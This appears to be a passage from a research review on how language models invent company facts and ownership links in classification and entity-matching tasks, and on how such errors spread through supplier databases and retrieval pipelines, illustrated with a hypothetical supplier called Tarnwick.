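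The best large-scale evidence on inventions within reasoning comes from Gekhman and colleagues. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each factual question 100 times, extracted the facts it recalled while reasoning, and checked each fact with a web search. They excluded reasoning with no facts or with facts they couldn't verify. They classed the rest as clean if all the facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false.

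| Question set | Right answers, clean reasoning | Right answers, hallucinated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could explain much of this gap, because they lead to more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared reasoning with and without false facts for the same question. They plotted the two accuracy rates against each other and fitted a line, which would have a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so the gap remained but was much smaller. Some of the remaining gap may come from the method, since random error in the rates for reasoning without false facts also lowers the slope.

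Gekhman and colleagues conclude that hallucinated facts make a hallucinated answer more likely. The association is well supported, but Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 sources, object to a causal reading because Gekhman and colleagues observed false facts and did not insert them. A model that recalls little about a subject could produce both a false fact and a wrong answer without one causing the other. The model may also mention a false fact and then discard it, and Yu and colleagues count an error as spreading only if later steps depend on it.

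Gekhman and colleagues switched off a model's reasoning and gave it a list of facts it had previously recalled. It produced more correct answers than when it was given meaningless text of similar length. This shows that recalled facts can help, and makes it plausible that false ones can do harm. To test that directly, researchers would have to give a model true and false versions of the same fact.

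In the same study, choosing only reasoning that recalled facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring the facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same two steps raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and then to 59.8%. Removing runs with false facts therefore added 1.1 percentage points on the first benchmark and 1.4 on the second.

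These results apply only loosely to the Tarnwick acquisition, because the researchers removed any statement that directly gave the answer, and "Tarnwick was acquired by Oberhaus Group" practically gives the label. The facts they kept were more like Tarnwick's founding year, which is related but does not answer the question. A false founding year could therefore be a warning that the model recalls little about Tarnwick, even if deleting the year would leave the label unchanged.

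### Gold Hills Mining and Sparton

Generated company descriptions show how an embellishment differs from other causes of a wrong label. In *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities*, Alam and Riloff trained industry classifiers on descriptions written by language models. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to use only publicly verifiable information and to avoid speculation. Llama nevertheless wrote that one company, Gold Hills Mining, Ltd., was "likely registered" with the US securities and mine-safety regulators and might belong to the National Mining Association.

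Neither claim seems to affect the industry label, because the company's name already contains "Gold" and "Mining". The claims are unsupported but not clearly false. Search results showed that the company's shares had traded on a US market, so a registration with the securities regulator is plausible. Alam and Riloff did not reclassify the company without the sentences, so we can only infer that the label would have stayed the same.

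The classifier mislabelled Sparton Corp, but apparently not because of an invention. Each sentence of GPT-4o mini's description could have passed a fact-check, but the description emphasised secondary activities such as medical instrumentation, and the classifier put the company under measuring, photographic and medical goods instead of electronics.

An omission caused a similar error with an investment fund, AmREIT Monthly Income & Growth Fund IV. The generated text lacked the financial context that would have identified it as a fund, so the classifier chose real estate. With text from search results, the classifier correctly chose holding and investment offices.

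These examples come from 25 cases that Alam and Riloff examined because the generated description led to a wrong label and the search text to a right one, so they are not a random sample. The comparison also changes the classifier along with the description, since the researchers trained a separate one on each type of text. A cleaner test of the Sparton error would keep one classifier and change only the order of the activities or the space given to each.

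### Embellishments that still matter

Whether an invented detail is harmless depends on the label. The purchasing department's labels don't depend on a company's age, but if the department later adds a category for suppliers founded before 1990, the false founding year of 1987 will put Tarnwick in it. Gold Hills' supposed registrations could change a label that records whether a company is regulated.

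A false detail can also affect the person who reviews the label. An exact founding year makes the explanation look researched, so a reviewer may accept the acquisition more readily. In that case, deleting the year would not change the model's label but could change the reviewer's decision. The department could test this by showing some reviewers the label with the year and others the same label without it.

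Storing the explanation carries the greatest risk. If someone copies 1987 into the supplier database, the next system to read Tarnwick's record will find the year there, with no sign that a model made it up.

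## Error rates measured in company classification and matching

The figure of 24 changed labels in the purchasing department's test is made up, and no published study appears to report a real one. The closest studies do only part of such a test. Some count wrong company labels without examining the reasons behind them, and others count unsupported relationships that no label depended on.

Some classifiers in use could invent company relationships. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that language-technology researchers report in their papers, includes a prompt for sorting authors' affiliations. An organisation counts as a "Large Company" if it is on the Forbes Global 2000 list or is an acquired subsidiary of a company on the list. The prompt contains the list, but the only information about the organisation is the affiliation string, such as a name and a city. If the model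 invented a takeover of a start-up by Samsung, it would label the start-up a "Large Company" instead of a "Non-Large Company". The prompt alone is not evidence of how often such errors happen.

### Labels from a name, a few fields or a full report

The closest test with sparse company records is *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports*, by Schmoll and Jatowt, though it counts wrong labels, not invented relationships. Five models had to identify which activities in the EU's sustainable-finance taxonomy each of 190 listed companies carried out. The right answers were the activities the companies had declared for 2023, an average of about six each.

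The models received one of three inputs: the company's name; its name, sector, revenue and number of employees; or its full annual report without the taxonomy section. Two of the models couldn't process texts as long as the reports. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | Name only | Short metadata | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.297 | 0.311 | 0.275 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.276 | 0.253 | 0.245 |
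| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.162 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.213 | 0.227 | not run |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.219 | 0.203 | not run |

All the scores are low, and each of the three models that received the reports did worst with them. The published averages are 0.249 for the name, 0.249 for the metadata and 0.226 for the report, but the report average leaves out two of the weaker models. For the three models that had all the inputs, the averages are 0.271, 0.272 and 0.227, so the gap is larger than in the published averages.

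Gemini 2.5 Flash found slightly more of the declared activities with the full report than with the metadata (52.6% compared with 49.3%), but the share of its labels that were right fell from 27.4% to 21.3%. An annual report mentions many projects and plans, which a model can mistake for activities that belong on the list. The prompt encouraged this with an instruction that including a plausible activity with some support in the text was better than missing one.

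Short metadata beat the full report when the model had to produce a list of activities, but not when it had to judge one activity at a time. Schmoll and Jatowt tested the single-activity questions on 30 companies and 116 activities. With metadata, 67.9% of the model's "yes" answers were right, but they covered only 10.8% of the declared activities. With the report, 48.7% were right and they covered 20.5%. These figures give an F1 of about 0.19 for the metadata and 0.29 for the report.

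Report length seems to be part of the problem. In a further test on 50 companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.280 working from the full report and 0.325 working from a summary of it. Adding a second step, in which the model checked each proposed activity, raised the full-report score to 0.329 but lowered the summary score to 0.296. In both cases the check removed correct labels along with wrong ones.

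These results suggest that more context does not always help. *InsurTech innovation using natural language processing* also reports that retrieved information substantially improved an open model's detailed four- and six-digit industry codes but had a mixed effect on the broad two-digit ones. Extra text helps if it contains evidence for the label in question. For Tarnwick, one line from a shareholder register would probably be more useful than a long report on the company's products.

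The good results with names alone may not carry over to Tarnwick either. The companies in the study had a median revenue of €2.78 billion and a median of 8,982 employees, and much has been written about firms of that size. If a model's training data covered a company, a few fields on sector and revenue add little, which would explain why the first two columns of the table are so similar.

Schmoll and Jatowt also found that company size was the most important factor in predicting how well the models did. That fits the same explanation, but their measure of importance does not show whether the models did better or worse on larger companies. Large companies may also differ in other ways, such as how many activities they declare. The study did not include a test with disguised names, which would help to separate these effects.

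### Stated confidence

The models also had to give a confidence score with their answers. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Schmoll and Jatowt measured the departure from this ideal with the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The formula sorts N answers into 15 bins by stated confidence. For each bin b, it takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and weights the gap by the number of answers in the bin, n_b. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

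Calibration errors ranged from 0.35 to 0.68. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best F1 but also the highest calibration error, 0.684 with the full reports. Only about 21% of its labels in that setting were correct, so if it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average stated confidence was roughly 90% (0.21 + 0.68).

Schmoll and Jatowt attribute the poor calibration partly to missing information, since companies choose their declared activities using internal knowledge that no model has. That can explain why so many labels were wrong, but not why the confidence was so high, because a model that stated 21% confidence in each of those labels would have been well calibrated on average. If the purchasing department accepted every label with a stated confidence above 90%, it could not assume that nine in ten were right. It would have to test the scores on suppliers whose owners it already knows,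 particularly if it uses a newer model.

### Invented relations in financial filings

An older study comes closer to counting invented relationships and wrong labels together. In *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators*, Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues (2024) gave three models 3,598 sentences from the financial reports of US-listed companies. Each sentence had two highlighted entities, and the model had to choose the relation between them from a short list that always included "no/other relation". The relation is the label in this task, so a model that invents a relation also gives a wrong label.

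The study defines a hallucination as an off-topic reply or a relation that is not on the list. It reports how often hallucinations occurred when experts had chosen "no/other relation". Across six prompts, the rate was 66% to 73% for GPT-4, 74% to 81% for PaLM 2 and 46% to 65% for MPT Instruct, a much smaller model that was also far less accurate overall.

The table's caption and the accompanying text indicate that the highest figure, 80.7% for PaLM 2, is a share of the sentences that experts had labelled "no/other relation". It cannot be a share of all PaLM 2's answers, because the model labelled between 57% and 59% of all the sentences correctly with the same type of prompt. The wording is less clear on whether a wrong choice from the list also counted as a hallucination.

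When Aguda and colleagues matched the invented relations to the closest options on the list, the most common matches were agreements, shareholdings, memberships and subsidiaries. Two of these concern ownership, as in the Tarnwick error, but the researchers did not report separate rates for those two.

Some of the replies counted as hallucinations may also be true. In one sentence, Mississippi Power Company was admitted to do business in Mississippi on December 23, 1924. The listed relations covered only the company's formation or acquisition on that date, so the experts rightly chose "no/other relation". The reply "was admitted to do business on" would be correct, but the study's definition would count it as a hallucination.

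Pairs of organisations were the hardest. GPT-4 scored an F1 of between 14 and 17 out of 100 on them, compared with about 80 on pairs of an organisation and a place. The experts' labels may be partly responsible. In one example sentence, Hawaii Gas signed licensing agreements with two indirect subsidiaries of Macquarie Group. The experts labelled Hawaii Gas itself as a subsidiary of Macquarie Group, which the sentence doesn't establish. The models chose "agreement with", which is also unsupported, because the agreements were with the two subsidiaries.

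The models in this study date from 2023. Both company names were already in the sentence, so the models, unlike the Tarnwick classifier, did not have to supply the second one.

### Relationships that the source does not contain

OpenSanctions, which maintains the data behind the matching benchmark by Smith and colleagues, uses language models to turn press releases and enforcement notices into structured records. In one example from its own work, described in *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction*, a model added a birth date, a birthplace and a "Family" relationship, none of which the original text indicated. In another example, the model created an entry for an unnamed suspect, although the prompt excluded such people.

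OpenSanctions says that most of the extracted data is entirely or mostly correct and that its analysts review all of it. The article is good evidence that the error occurs in practice, but it gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how common the error is. The invented relationship also did not determine a label.

Almost the only error rates for more recent models come from a small test that the company Scidonia ran and published itself as *Ghost Entities*. Three models extracted relationships from eight documents and cited a supporting phrase for each relationship. The cited phrase did not support 11.5% of the relationships from GPT-5.4, 1.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.5% of those from Gemini 3 Pro. All three models have since been superseded.

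One document strongly affected GPT-5.4's result. Of the 231 relationships the model produced for a Wikipedia article about language models, 169 had no support in the cited phrase. The model had linked papers to their authors but cited only the papers' titles. Scidonia found that most of the flagged relationships it checked were true, and concluded that the models had recalled them from training.

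Wikipedia reference lists usually name each cited paper's authors, so GPT-5.4 may instead have read the names there and cited the wrong phrase. The test can't distinguish a bad citation from a claim that nothing in the document supports. When Scidonia added a second pass in which a model checked each relationship against its cited phrase, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 0.2%. The article does not report how many true and useful relationships the check removed.

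Counts of invented facts can also be too high when the reference data is incomplete, as ownership registries are. Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025), in *Kastor*, trained small language models to extract people's names and dates of birth and death from the introductions of Wikipedia articles. They compared the results with DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. An annotator then checked the extracted facts that DBpedia lacked against the texts. Depending on the model, between 32% and 68% of these apparent errors were correct.

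The study also found a possible cause of real inventions. A model trained only on people whose database entries contained all the required fields added an average of 198 wrong facts on the test set, compared with 27 for a model trained on incomplete entries as well. The first model had apparently learned to fill in a field whether or not the text contained the value. A company classifier could learn something similar from a prompt in which every example company has a known parent, although Ringwald and colleagues did not test companies or such prompts.

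In broader tests, the rate of factual errors varies widely between models. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compared twenty models and found rates of fabricated information from 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.0% for Mistral 3. These rates cover fabrications of any kind, so they are not estimates of how often models invent ownership relationships.

Two other studies suggest why a model might name a false owner. *FactNet* (2026) tested models on 2,000 general facts without giving them a source. Of the wrong answers, 34% came from confusing related entities with similar names, and GPT-4o declined to answer only 2.8% of the questions. In *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (2025), which includes a dataset on company ownership, the most common error was answering with the entities that appeared most often in the question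 sets. Both studies scored answers to questions, not company labels.

### False matches between records

Entity-matching studies count a different kind of error, such as false matches, which treat two separate people or companies as one. These errors are not claims about ownership. The studies below also do not cover the problem in Gupta's benchmark, where names often give no sign of a real corporate link.

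Smith and colleagues tested language models and an older rule-based matcher on samples from their sanctions dataset. The table shows some of the results with the study's standard prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the study's reported shares of right and wrong decisions.

| Matcher | F1 (out of 100) | False match rate | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 91.3 | 62% | 0.5% |
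| Claude 3 Haiku | 92.7 | 49% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 95.2 | 29% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5 | 3% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8 | 13% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5 | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 4% | 0.9% |

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same F1, but GPT-5 Nano accepted 29% of the unrelated pairs as matches and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 3%. F1 doesn't show this difference because about 77% of the pairs are true matches, so a program that answered "same" every time would have an F1 of 87.0.

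A third of the pairs are matches that follow automatically from an earlier decision to merge two records. These matches don't affect the false match rate, which depends only on unrelated pairs. The unrelated pairs are harder than average because an earlier step removed pairs of records with nothing obvious in common, so the false match rates would probably be much lower for pairs drawn at random. Companies and other organisations make up 23% of the pairs, but the study does not give their error rates separately.

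The standard prompt also favours matches. It makes "same" the default unless the model finds proof of a difference, and missing data does not count as proof. For example, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons are both called Khalid Mehmood. Their identity numbers, fathers' names and addresses show that they are different people. If those fields were blank, the instructions would require the model to label them as the same person, so a sparse record would produce a false match even if the model invented nothing.

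*Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove, 2025), a study from Spain's central bank, reports much higher error rates, but from very few cases. It compared the declared names of 65 Portuguese companies with their official names. Qwen2.5 accepted 40% of the cases it should have rejected, and Mistral and Microsoft Copilot accepted 80%.

The published scores are consistent with 63 cases, of which only five should have been rejected. The 80% error rate therefore represents four errors in those five cases, and the 40% rate represents two. With so few cases, a 95% interval for the 80% rate runs from about 28% to 99%. Accepting every name would have given 92.1% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for Copilot, a difference of one company.

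The abstract gives false positive rates of 40% to 80% for the chat models and 20% to 40% for traditional text comparison, yet it describes the chat models' rates as lower. A model could also have identified the right company and still be counted as giving a false positive, because Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove rejected some names for being misspelled or outdated.

*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) measured matching errors on a much larger scale, using about a million company entries from the Swiss commercial registry. It grouped the entries by name and checked the groups against official company numbers. Of the pairs that the method treated as the same company, 26.7% had different numbers. The method also missed 57.8% of the pairs that shared a number. These figures measure identity errors, which can also create false ownership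 links. If a system merges an independent company with a subsidiary of the same name, it wrongly assigns the subsidiary's parent to the independent company.

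## How one false link affects later decisions

Company databases keep their entries, so a wrong label can do more harm there than if someone used it once and discarded it. If the purchasing department copies "Oberhaus Group" into Tarnwick's blank parent field, the record will support the label SUBSIDIARY. A model that uses only the record will then choose that label, and checking its explanation against the record won't reveal the error.

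Storing a remark can also remove signs of doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found, in constructed tests of access requests, that two memory products for AI agents rewrote hedged remarks as unqualified statements of fact. The agents then trusted these statements because of their confident wording, regardless of the source.

Deleting the original entry may not remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule in an agent's memory can shape its later actions, and how the agent can then derive the same rule again from the records of those actions. Similarly, if the department clears Tarnwick's parent field but keeps a spending report that lists Tarnwick under Oberhaus, a model that later reads the report could restore the link.

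### How one link joins two families

Membership of a corporate family is transitive. If Pellbrook is in the same family as Tarnwick, and Tarnwick is in the same family as Oberhaus, then Pellbrook and Oberhaus are in the same family. Software uses this rule to group companies without comparing every pair.

Suppose Tarnwick really owns a small firm called Pellbrook Sensors. The database then contains a true link between Pellbrook and Tarnwick and a false one between Tarnwick and Oberhaus. From these, the software infers that Oberhaus also controls Pellbrook, although no model produced that link. Wrongly joining a family of m companies to a family of n companies creates m × n false pairs. If the Oberhaus family has 40 members, the invented acquisition creates 2 × 40 = 80. The department's spending report would add its purchases from Tarnwick and Pellbrook to the Oberhaus total, and a buyer might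 ask Oberhaus for a discount on goods it doesn't sell.

Gui and Shen (2026) proved in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* that if an entity matcher gives only one wrong answer, a false merge affects only the two entities involved, however many others the database contains. Correct answers keep the rest apart. They studied software that skips any comparison settled by earlier answers. For two entities with three records each, one wrong "same" answer causes about 2.1 wrong pairs on average, compared with nine for a complete merger. The average is lower because the software often skips the comparison that would produce the wrong answer.

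Large databases rarely contain just one error, and each false link can imply others, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A must also match C. In *TransClean*, De Meer Pardo and Braschler (2025) tested two matchers on synthetic company records, with about 174,000 records in the test set. Of the pairs that DistilBERT, a small language model, accepted, 85.9% were right. When the researchers also counted the implied pairs, the figure fell to 0.02%, which made DistilBERT's groups of records useless. For a stronger matcher, CLER, it fell only from 97.7% to 87.5%, while recall rose from 77.8% to 86.9%, so its overall F1 improved slightly.

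Implied pairs can also help to find false links. De Meer Pardo and Braschler ran CLER on about 69,000 pairs that its own links implied, and it rejected 48,500 of them. Each rejection suggests that a link somewhere in the chain is wrong. Their method, which also used 10,000 checked pairs, removed 78% of CLER's false matches and only 1.9% of its true ones. The check would probably work less well for corporate families. A matcher might reject Pellbrook and Oberhaus because their names have nothing in common, but it would reject Blue Aerospace and HEICO, which are related, for the same reason.

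Sparse records are especially likely to join unrelated groups, because they contain little that could contradict a match. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri et al., 2026) gives the example of two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle, and a third record that contains only the name. The matcher links the third record to both restaurants, and the software merges all three records without comparing the restaurants' addresses.

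In tests by Pavani and colleagues, following every chain of links raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 on a set of citation records but lowered it from 0.667 to 0.002 on a set of five million records. They recommend comparing a few members of each group directly before merging the groups, which kept F1 on the larger set at 0.667. They also recommend stricter thresholds for sparse records. Their rule of thumb is that following every chain is safe when a matcher's precision, the share of its accepted pairs that are right, is above 0.9. But on a set of geographical records, following the chains lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771, even though precision had been 0.994 beforehand.

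De Meer Pardo, Lehmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *GraLMatch* that after a real acquisition, a data provider may replace the acquired company's identifier with the buyer's. Software that relies on the identifier can then wrongly treat the two companies as one. In their benchmark, they deliberately count the records of a buyer and the company it absorbed as matches. Under that rule, an invented acquisition would make Tarnwick and Oberhaus a single company in the database.

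### Better pairs, but not better families

Because of these effects, a system can get better at judging pairs of companies without getting better at grouping them. Gupta tested this on CORPFAM, the benchmark of US federal suppliers, using the 902 families with at least two subsidiaries. The software linked companies whose names were similar enough and treated every connected set as a family. In one condition it compared only pairs that shared a distinctive word, and in the other it compared all pairs within the same part of the data.

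| | Pairs sharing a word | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 5,080 | 536,130 |
| F1 on pairs | 32.2 | 39.4 |
| Families recovered exactly | 16.6% | 14.9% |

Gupta argues that exact recovery declined because the extra candidates introduced false links, which then merged separate families. The evidence for a decline is weak, though. The percentages correspond to 30 and 27 exact recoveries in a test set of only 181 families, and their confidence intervals overlap.

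False mergers may not be the whole explanation. Gupta also measured recall, the share of each company's true family that ended up in its group, and it fell slightly, from 45.4% to 45.1%. Adding links can't lower recall, because it can only make groups larger. The similarity threshold for all pairs was presumably stricter, which could have split some families that the other condition had recovered. The experiment does support Gupta's narrower conclusion that a higher score on pairs need not mean more correct families.

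### Larger groups and a lower bar

So far, the matcher's judgment of a pair has not depended on earlier decisions. A language model's judgment can, because many systems show the model all the records already in a group and ask whether a new one belongs there. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the group's size affects the answer, and they call the effect they found profile accretion. (This is a different team from the one behind *RFEval*.)

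The experiment used French public procurement records, in which a registration number identifies each legal entity. For each of 266 entities, models received 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 verified records, followed by a new record from either the same entity or a different company with a similar name. The new record stayed the same as the number of verified records increased. Each record gave a name, city and postcode, and the model had to answer YES or NO.

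The table compares groups of one record with groups of 16. AUC (also called AUROC) measures how well a model ranks true members above outsiders. The last column shows recall with 16 records after the researchers raised the threshold to keep the false match rate at its one-record level.

| Model | False match rate (%) | Recall (%) | AUC | Recall at the original false match rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
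| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 → 25.0 | 22.6 → 58.6 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1 → 37.6 | 22.2 → 86.1 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5 → 36.8 | 18.4 → 87.6 | 0.72 → 0.80 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4 → 33.8 | 42.5 → 81.2 | 0.72 → 0.80 | 51.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1 → 17.7 | 14.3 → 44.4 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4 → 24.1 | 2.6 → 62.4 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 4.5 |

The false match rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. It also rose for two commercial models tested on 100 of the entities, from 0.5% to 24.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to 22.0% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

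Most of the rise in recall came from a lower threshold for acceptance rather than a better ability to tell members from outsiders. With 16 records, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 233 of the 266 true members instead of 49, but it also accepted 196 of the 532 outsiders instead of 24. Its AUC rose by only 0.08, so the additional records helped it tell the two groups apart a little. At the original false match rate, only Qwen3-32B clearly gained recall from the additional records, and three models lost some.

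The content of the added records seems to matter, because a longer prompt doesn't explain the shift. When Han and colleagues repeated a single record 16 times, the false match rate fell for five models and rose by about one point for the sixth. Each different record adds another city or word that an outsider might share, while the outsider's differences from the group stay the same. Three of the models accepted outsiders that they had rejected when they compared each outsider with the 16 records one at a time.

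### One wrong member

Han and colleagues then tested what happens after a false match. They took groups of four verified records and replaced one record with one from an outside company, still telling the model that all four were verified. They then showed the model another record from that outside company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted it in 55.1% of cases, compared with 30.8% when the group contained no outside record. Acceptance rose in all six open models, by 16 to 32 percentage points. The group's size was the same in both conditions, so the wrong record caused the increase.

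For Haiku 5.5, acceptance rose from 7.5% to 14.2%. For Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, it rose from 13.2% to 24.5%. Sonnet 5's rise without reasoning was smaller and could have been chance.

The model's answer is partly reasonable, because it was given a false record as verified and the new record does resemble it. A better model might make the same mistake, just as a careful classifier would trust the false entry in Tarnwick's parent field. Gui and Shen's estimate of total harm assumes that errors are independent, but here one false merge makes another from the same company more likely. This limits how far their result applies to language models.

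### Where the effect disappears

Profile accretion did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian procurement records, which included a full address. One record was usually enough to identify the company. With only one record to compare, the models recognised between 77% and 99% of true members, and adding more records did not significantly raise any model's false match rate. Adding street addresses to the French records did not remove the effect, so it depends on whether the fields identify the company rather than on how many fields there are.

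However, verified records did not prevent further errors once a wrong record was among them. In the Czech and Bulgarian data, when one of four verified records was replaced with a record from an outsider, Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance of that outsider's other records rose from 2.4% to 67.5%.

The study did not show that any false match came from an invented fact. The main tests recorded only a YES or NO, and similar names could explain the errors. The models were asked whether records belonged to the same legal entity, and the prompt told them to treat separate companies in a group as different, so the results don't measure how often models invent owners. The French test covered only entities with at least 17 supplier entries each, whereas 88% of the legal entities in the database had only one.

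### Raising the threshold

Some obvious remedies did little. Showing Qwen2.5-32B only the last four members of a group of 16 lowered its false match rate from 36.8% to 29.9%, still far above the 4.5% with one member. Telling models to look for signs of a different company raised the rate for two models.

A stricter threshold worked, and the researchers chose it using records whose correct groups they already knew. They built 80 sets of easily confused companies, with 2,572 records in total, and had the models group the records as they arrived. The baseline compared each new record only with the first member of a group. The alternative showed the model up to 16 members, and the researchers chose the threshold that gave it the highest recall on the training sets without lowering precision below the baseline's.

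On the remaining sets, recall was 1.3 to 2.1 times the baseline for five models and about equal to the baseline for Qwen3-32B. Han and colleagues detected no loss of precision, but the test was too small to rule one out, and for one model the loss could have been as large as 10 points. Mistral's recall nearly doubled, but only to 2.9%.

In these tests, a single threshold worked as well as separate ones for each group size. Rechecking members later against the first record to find false ones took 3.00 model calls per record instead of 2.37 and did not improve F1.

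The threshold needs a usable score. In groups of eight or more, Qwen2.5-32B gave 83% of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.9999. Han and colleagues therefore suggest log-odds, which still distinguish between probabilities that round to 1. They could not obtain token probabilities for the Claude models, so a department using one would need another score, such as the share of repeated runs that answer YES.

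## Supplying evidence from search, registries and ownership graphs

If Tarnwick's record included a current list of its shareholders, the model would not need to guess who owns the company. Many systems try to supply this evidence with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents or database entries and adds them to the prompt. The purchasing department would have to identify the company, fetch evidence about its owner, add it to the prompt and then ask for a label.

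Each step can fail. Suppose the department identifies the right company 95% of the time, finds current ownership evidence for 70% of those companies, and gets a label that fits the evidence in 95% of those cases. The process then works for

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 63%

of suppliers. In this made-up example, most of the shortfall comes from missing evidence, and a supplier without evidence leaves the model with the same sparse record as before.

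The studies below measured errors related to invented company relationships, such as wrong industry codes and wrong answers to questions about owners. None of them counted invented acquisitions that changed a label.

### Finding the right company

Tarnwick's record has no registration number, so the department would have to search by name or web domain. A name search can return results for other firms with similar names. In *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities*, the search text for Gold Hills Mining, Ltd. included a catalogue entry for 1890s photographs of the Gold Hill Mining and Milling Company. Such a mix-up is unlikely to affect the industry code much, because both firms are in mining, but it could easily lead to the wrong owner being recorded.

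Database searches can also produce false company relationships. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) compared three ways of answering questions from 167,050 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some questions asked for every company where a named person was a director or officer, along with each company's subsidiaries and cybersecurity risks. In one system, the model wrote its own database queries and matched people by surname. When asked about Monica Lozano, it included Mondelez and Ternium in its answer, but those companies are linked to two other people named Lozano. All six false answers in the study were errors of this kind.

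Another system first found the person's SEC identification number and then used only records with that number. It passed 14 of 15 attempts at these questions and made no false statements. Both systems used the same model, so the difference came from the design. The evidence is limited because there were only five questions, each asked three times, and Amin wrote both the questions and the system that did best. The questions also tested confusion between people, not between companies.

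The first system's database stored company names in lower case and without endings such as "Inc.", but the model's instructions did not mention this at first. Amin added this information to improve the system, and noticed that the model then declined fewer questions about people and gave more false answers. The storage format could also make companies hard to tell apart, because Tarnwick Controls Ltd and a German firm called Tarnwick Controls GmbH would be stored under the same name.

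### Fetching evidence about that company

The third system in Amin's study used similarity search. It divided the filings' risk sections into 508,714 passages, turned each into a vector, and retrieved the eight passages whose vectors were closest to the question's. When Amin asked about Moderna's supply-chain risks, the top results came from other companies, including Nvidia and Entegris. The passages were about supply chains, but a passage's vector carries little information about which company it belongs to.

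The same question had worked when the database held only one month of filings. Amin expects that restricting the search to the company's identification number would fix the problem, but this fix again depends on identifying the company correctly.

Ownership information may also be in a different document from the one the software searches. Of 151 subsidiary names that Amin checked, only one appeared in its parent's risk section. The names were in a separate list attached to the annual report, so a better search of the risk sections would not have found the other 150.

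A partial list can be misleading too. Database queries often limit the number of rows they return, and a group with hundreds of subsidiaries can use up the whole limit. Amin found that the model would then report that the other companies in the query had no subsidiaries. The purchasing department could therefore mistake a real subsidiary for an independent company. Amin's best system avoided the problem by using fixed software instead of the model to look up each company's subsidiaries. It used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the system in which the model wrote the database queries.

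### Web search and the model's own summaries

A department without access to a suitable database could search the web, or ask the model to describe the company before labelling it. Alam and Riloff compared these two approaches on 5,400 mostly little-known organisations, each in one of 27 industry categories.

For the web search, they entered each organisation's name into Google and joined the text snippets from the top ten results. For the descriptions, they asked GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B to summarise each organisation from its name alone. They then gave GPT-4o mini the name and one of these texts and asked for an industry code. In a second experiment, they trained the model on labelled examples first. They repeated both experiments with 3,400 US healthcare providers in 17 specialties.

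The table gives GPT-4o mini's F1 scores in percent, averaged so that every category counts equally.

| Text supplied with the name | Industry, prompted | Industry, trained | Healthcare, prompted | Healthcare, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | not tested | 2.1 | not tested |
| Llama's summary | 46.4 | 64.9 | 1.0 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o mini's own summary | 49.7 | 66.4 | 4.6 | 22.1 |
| Search snippets | 60.1 | 81.7 | 25.6 | 72.8 |
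| Snippets and Llama's summary | not tested | 82.3 | not tested | 72.9 |
| Snippets and own summary | not tested | 82.2 | not tested | 70.5 |

Without training, the model's own summary raised its industry score by 3.3 points, compared with 13.7 for search snippets. Llama's summary made no difference.

There is a simple reason to expect little from a model's own summary. Let x be the company's name, θ the model's weights, z the summary and y the true label. The model writes z using only x and θ, so

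p(y | x, z, θ) = p(y | x, θ).

Writing a summary can help a model recall facts about the company that it would otherwise have missed, which could explain the 3.3 points. But the summary adds no information beyond the name and what is already stored in the weights. Only text from outside the model, such as search results, can add facts that the weights don't contain.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. A current one would probably recall more of these organisations, but it would still have the same limitation with companies it had learned nothing about.

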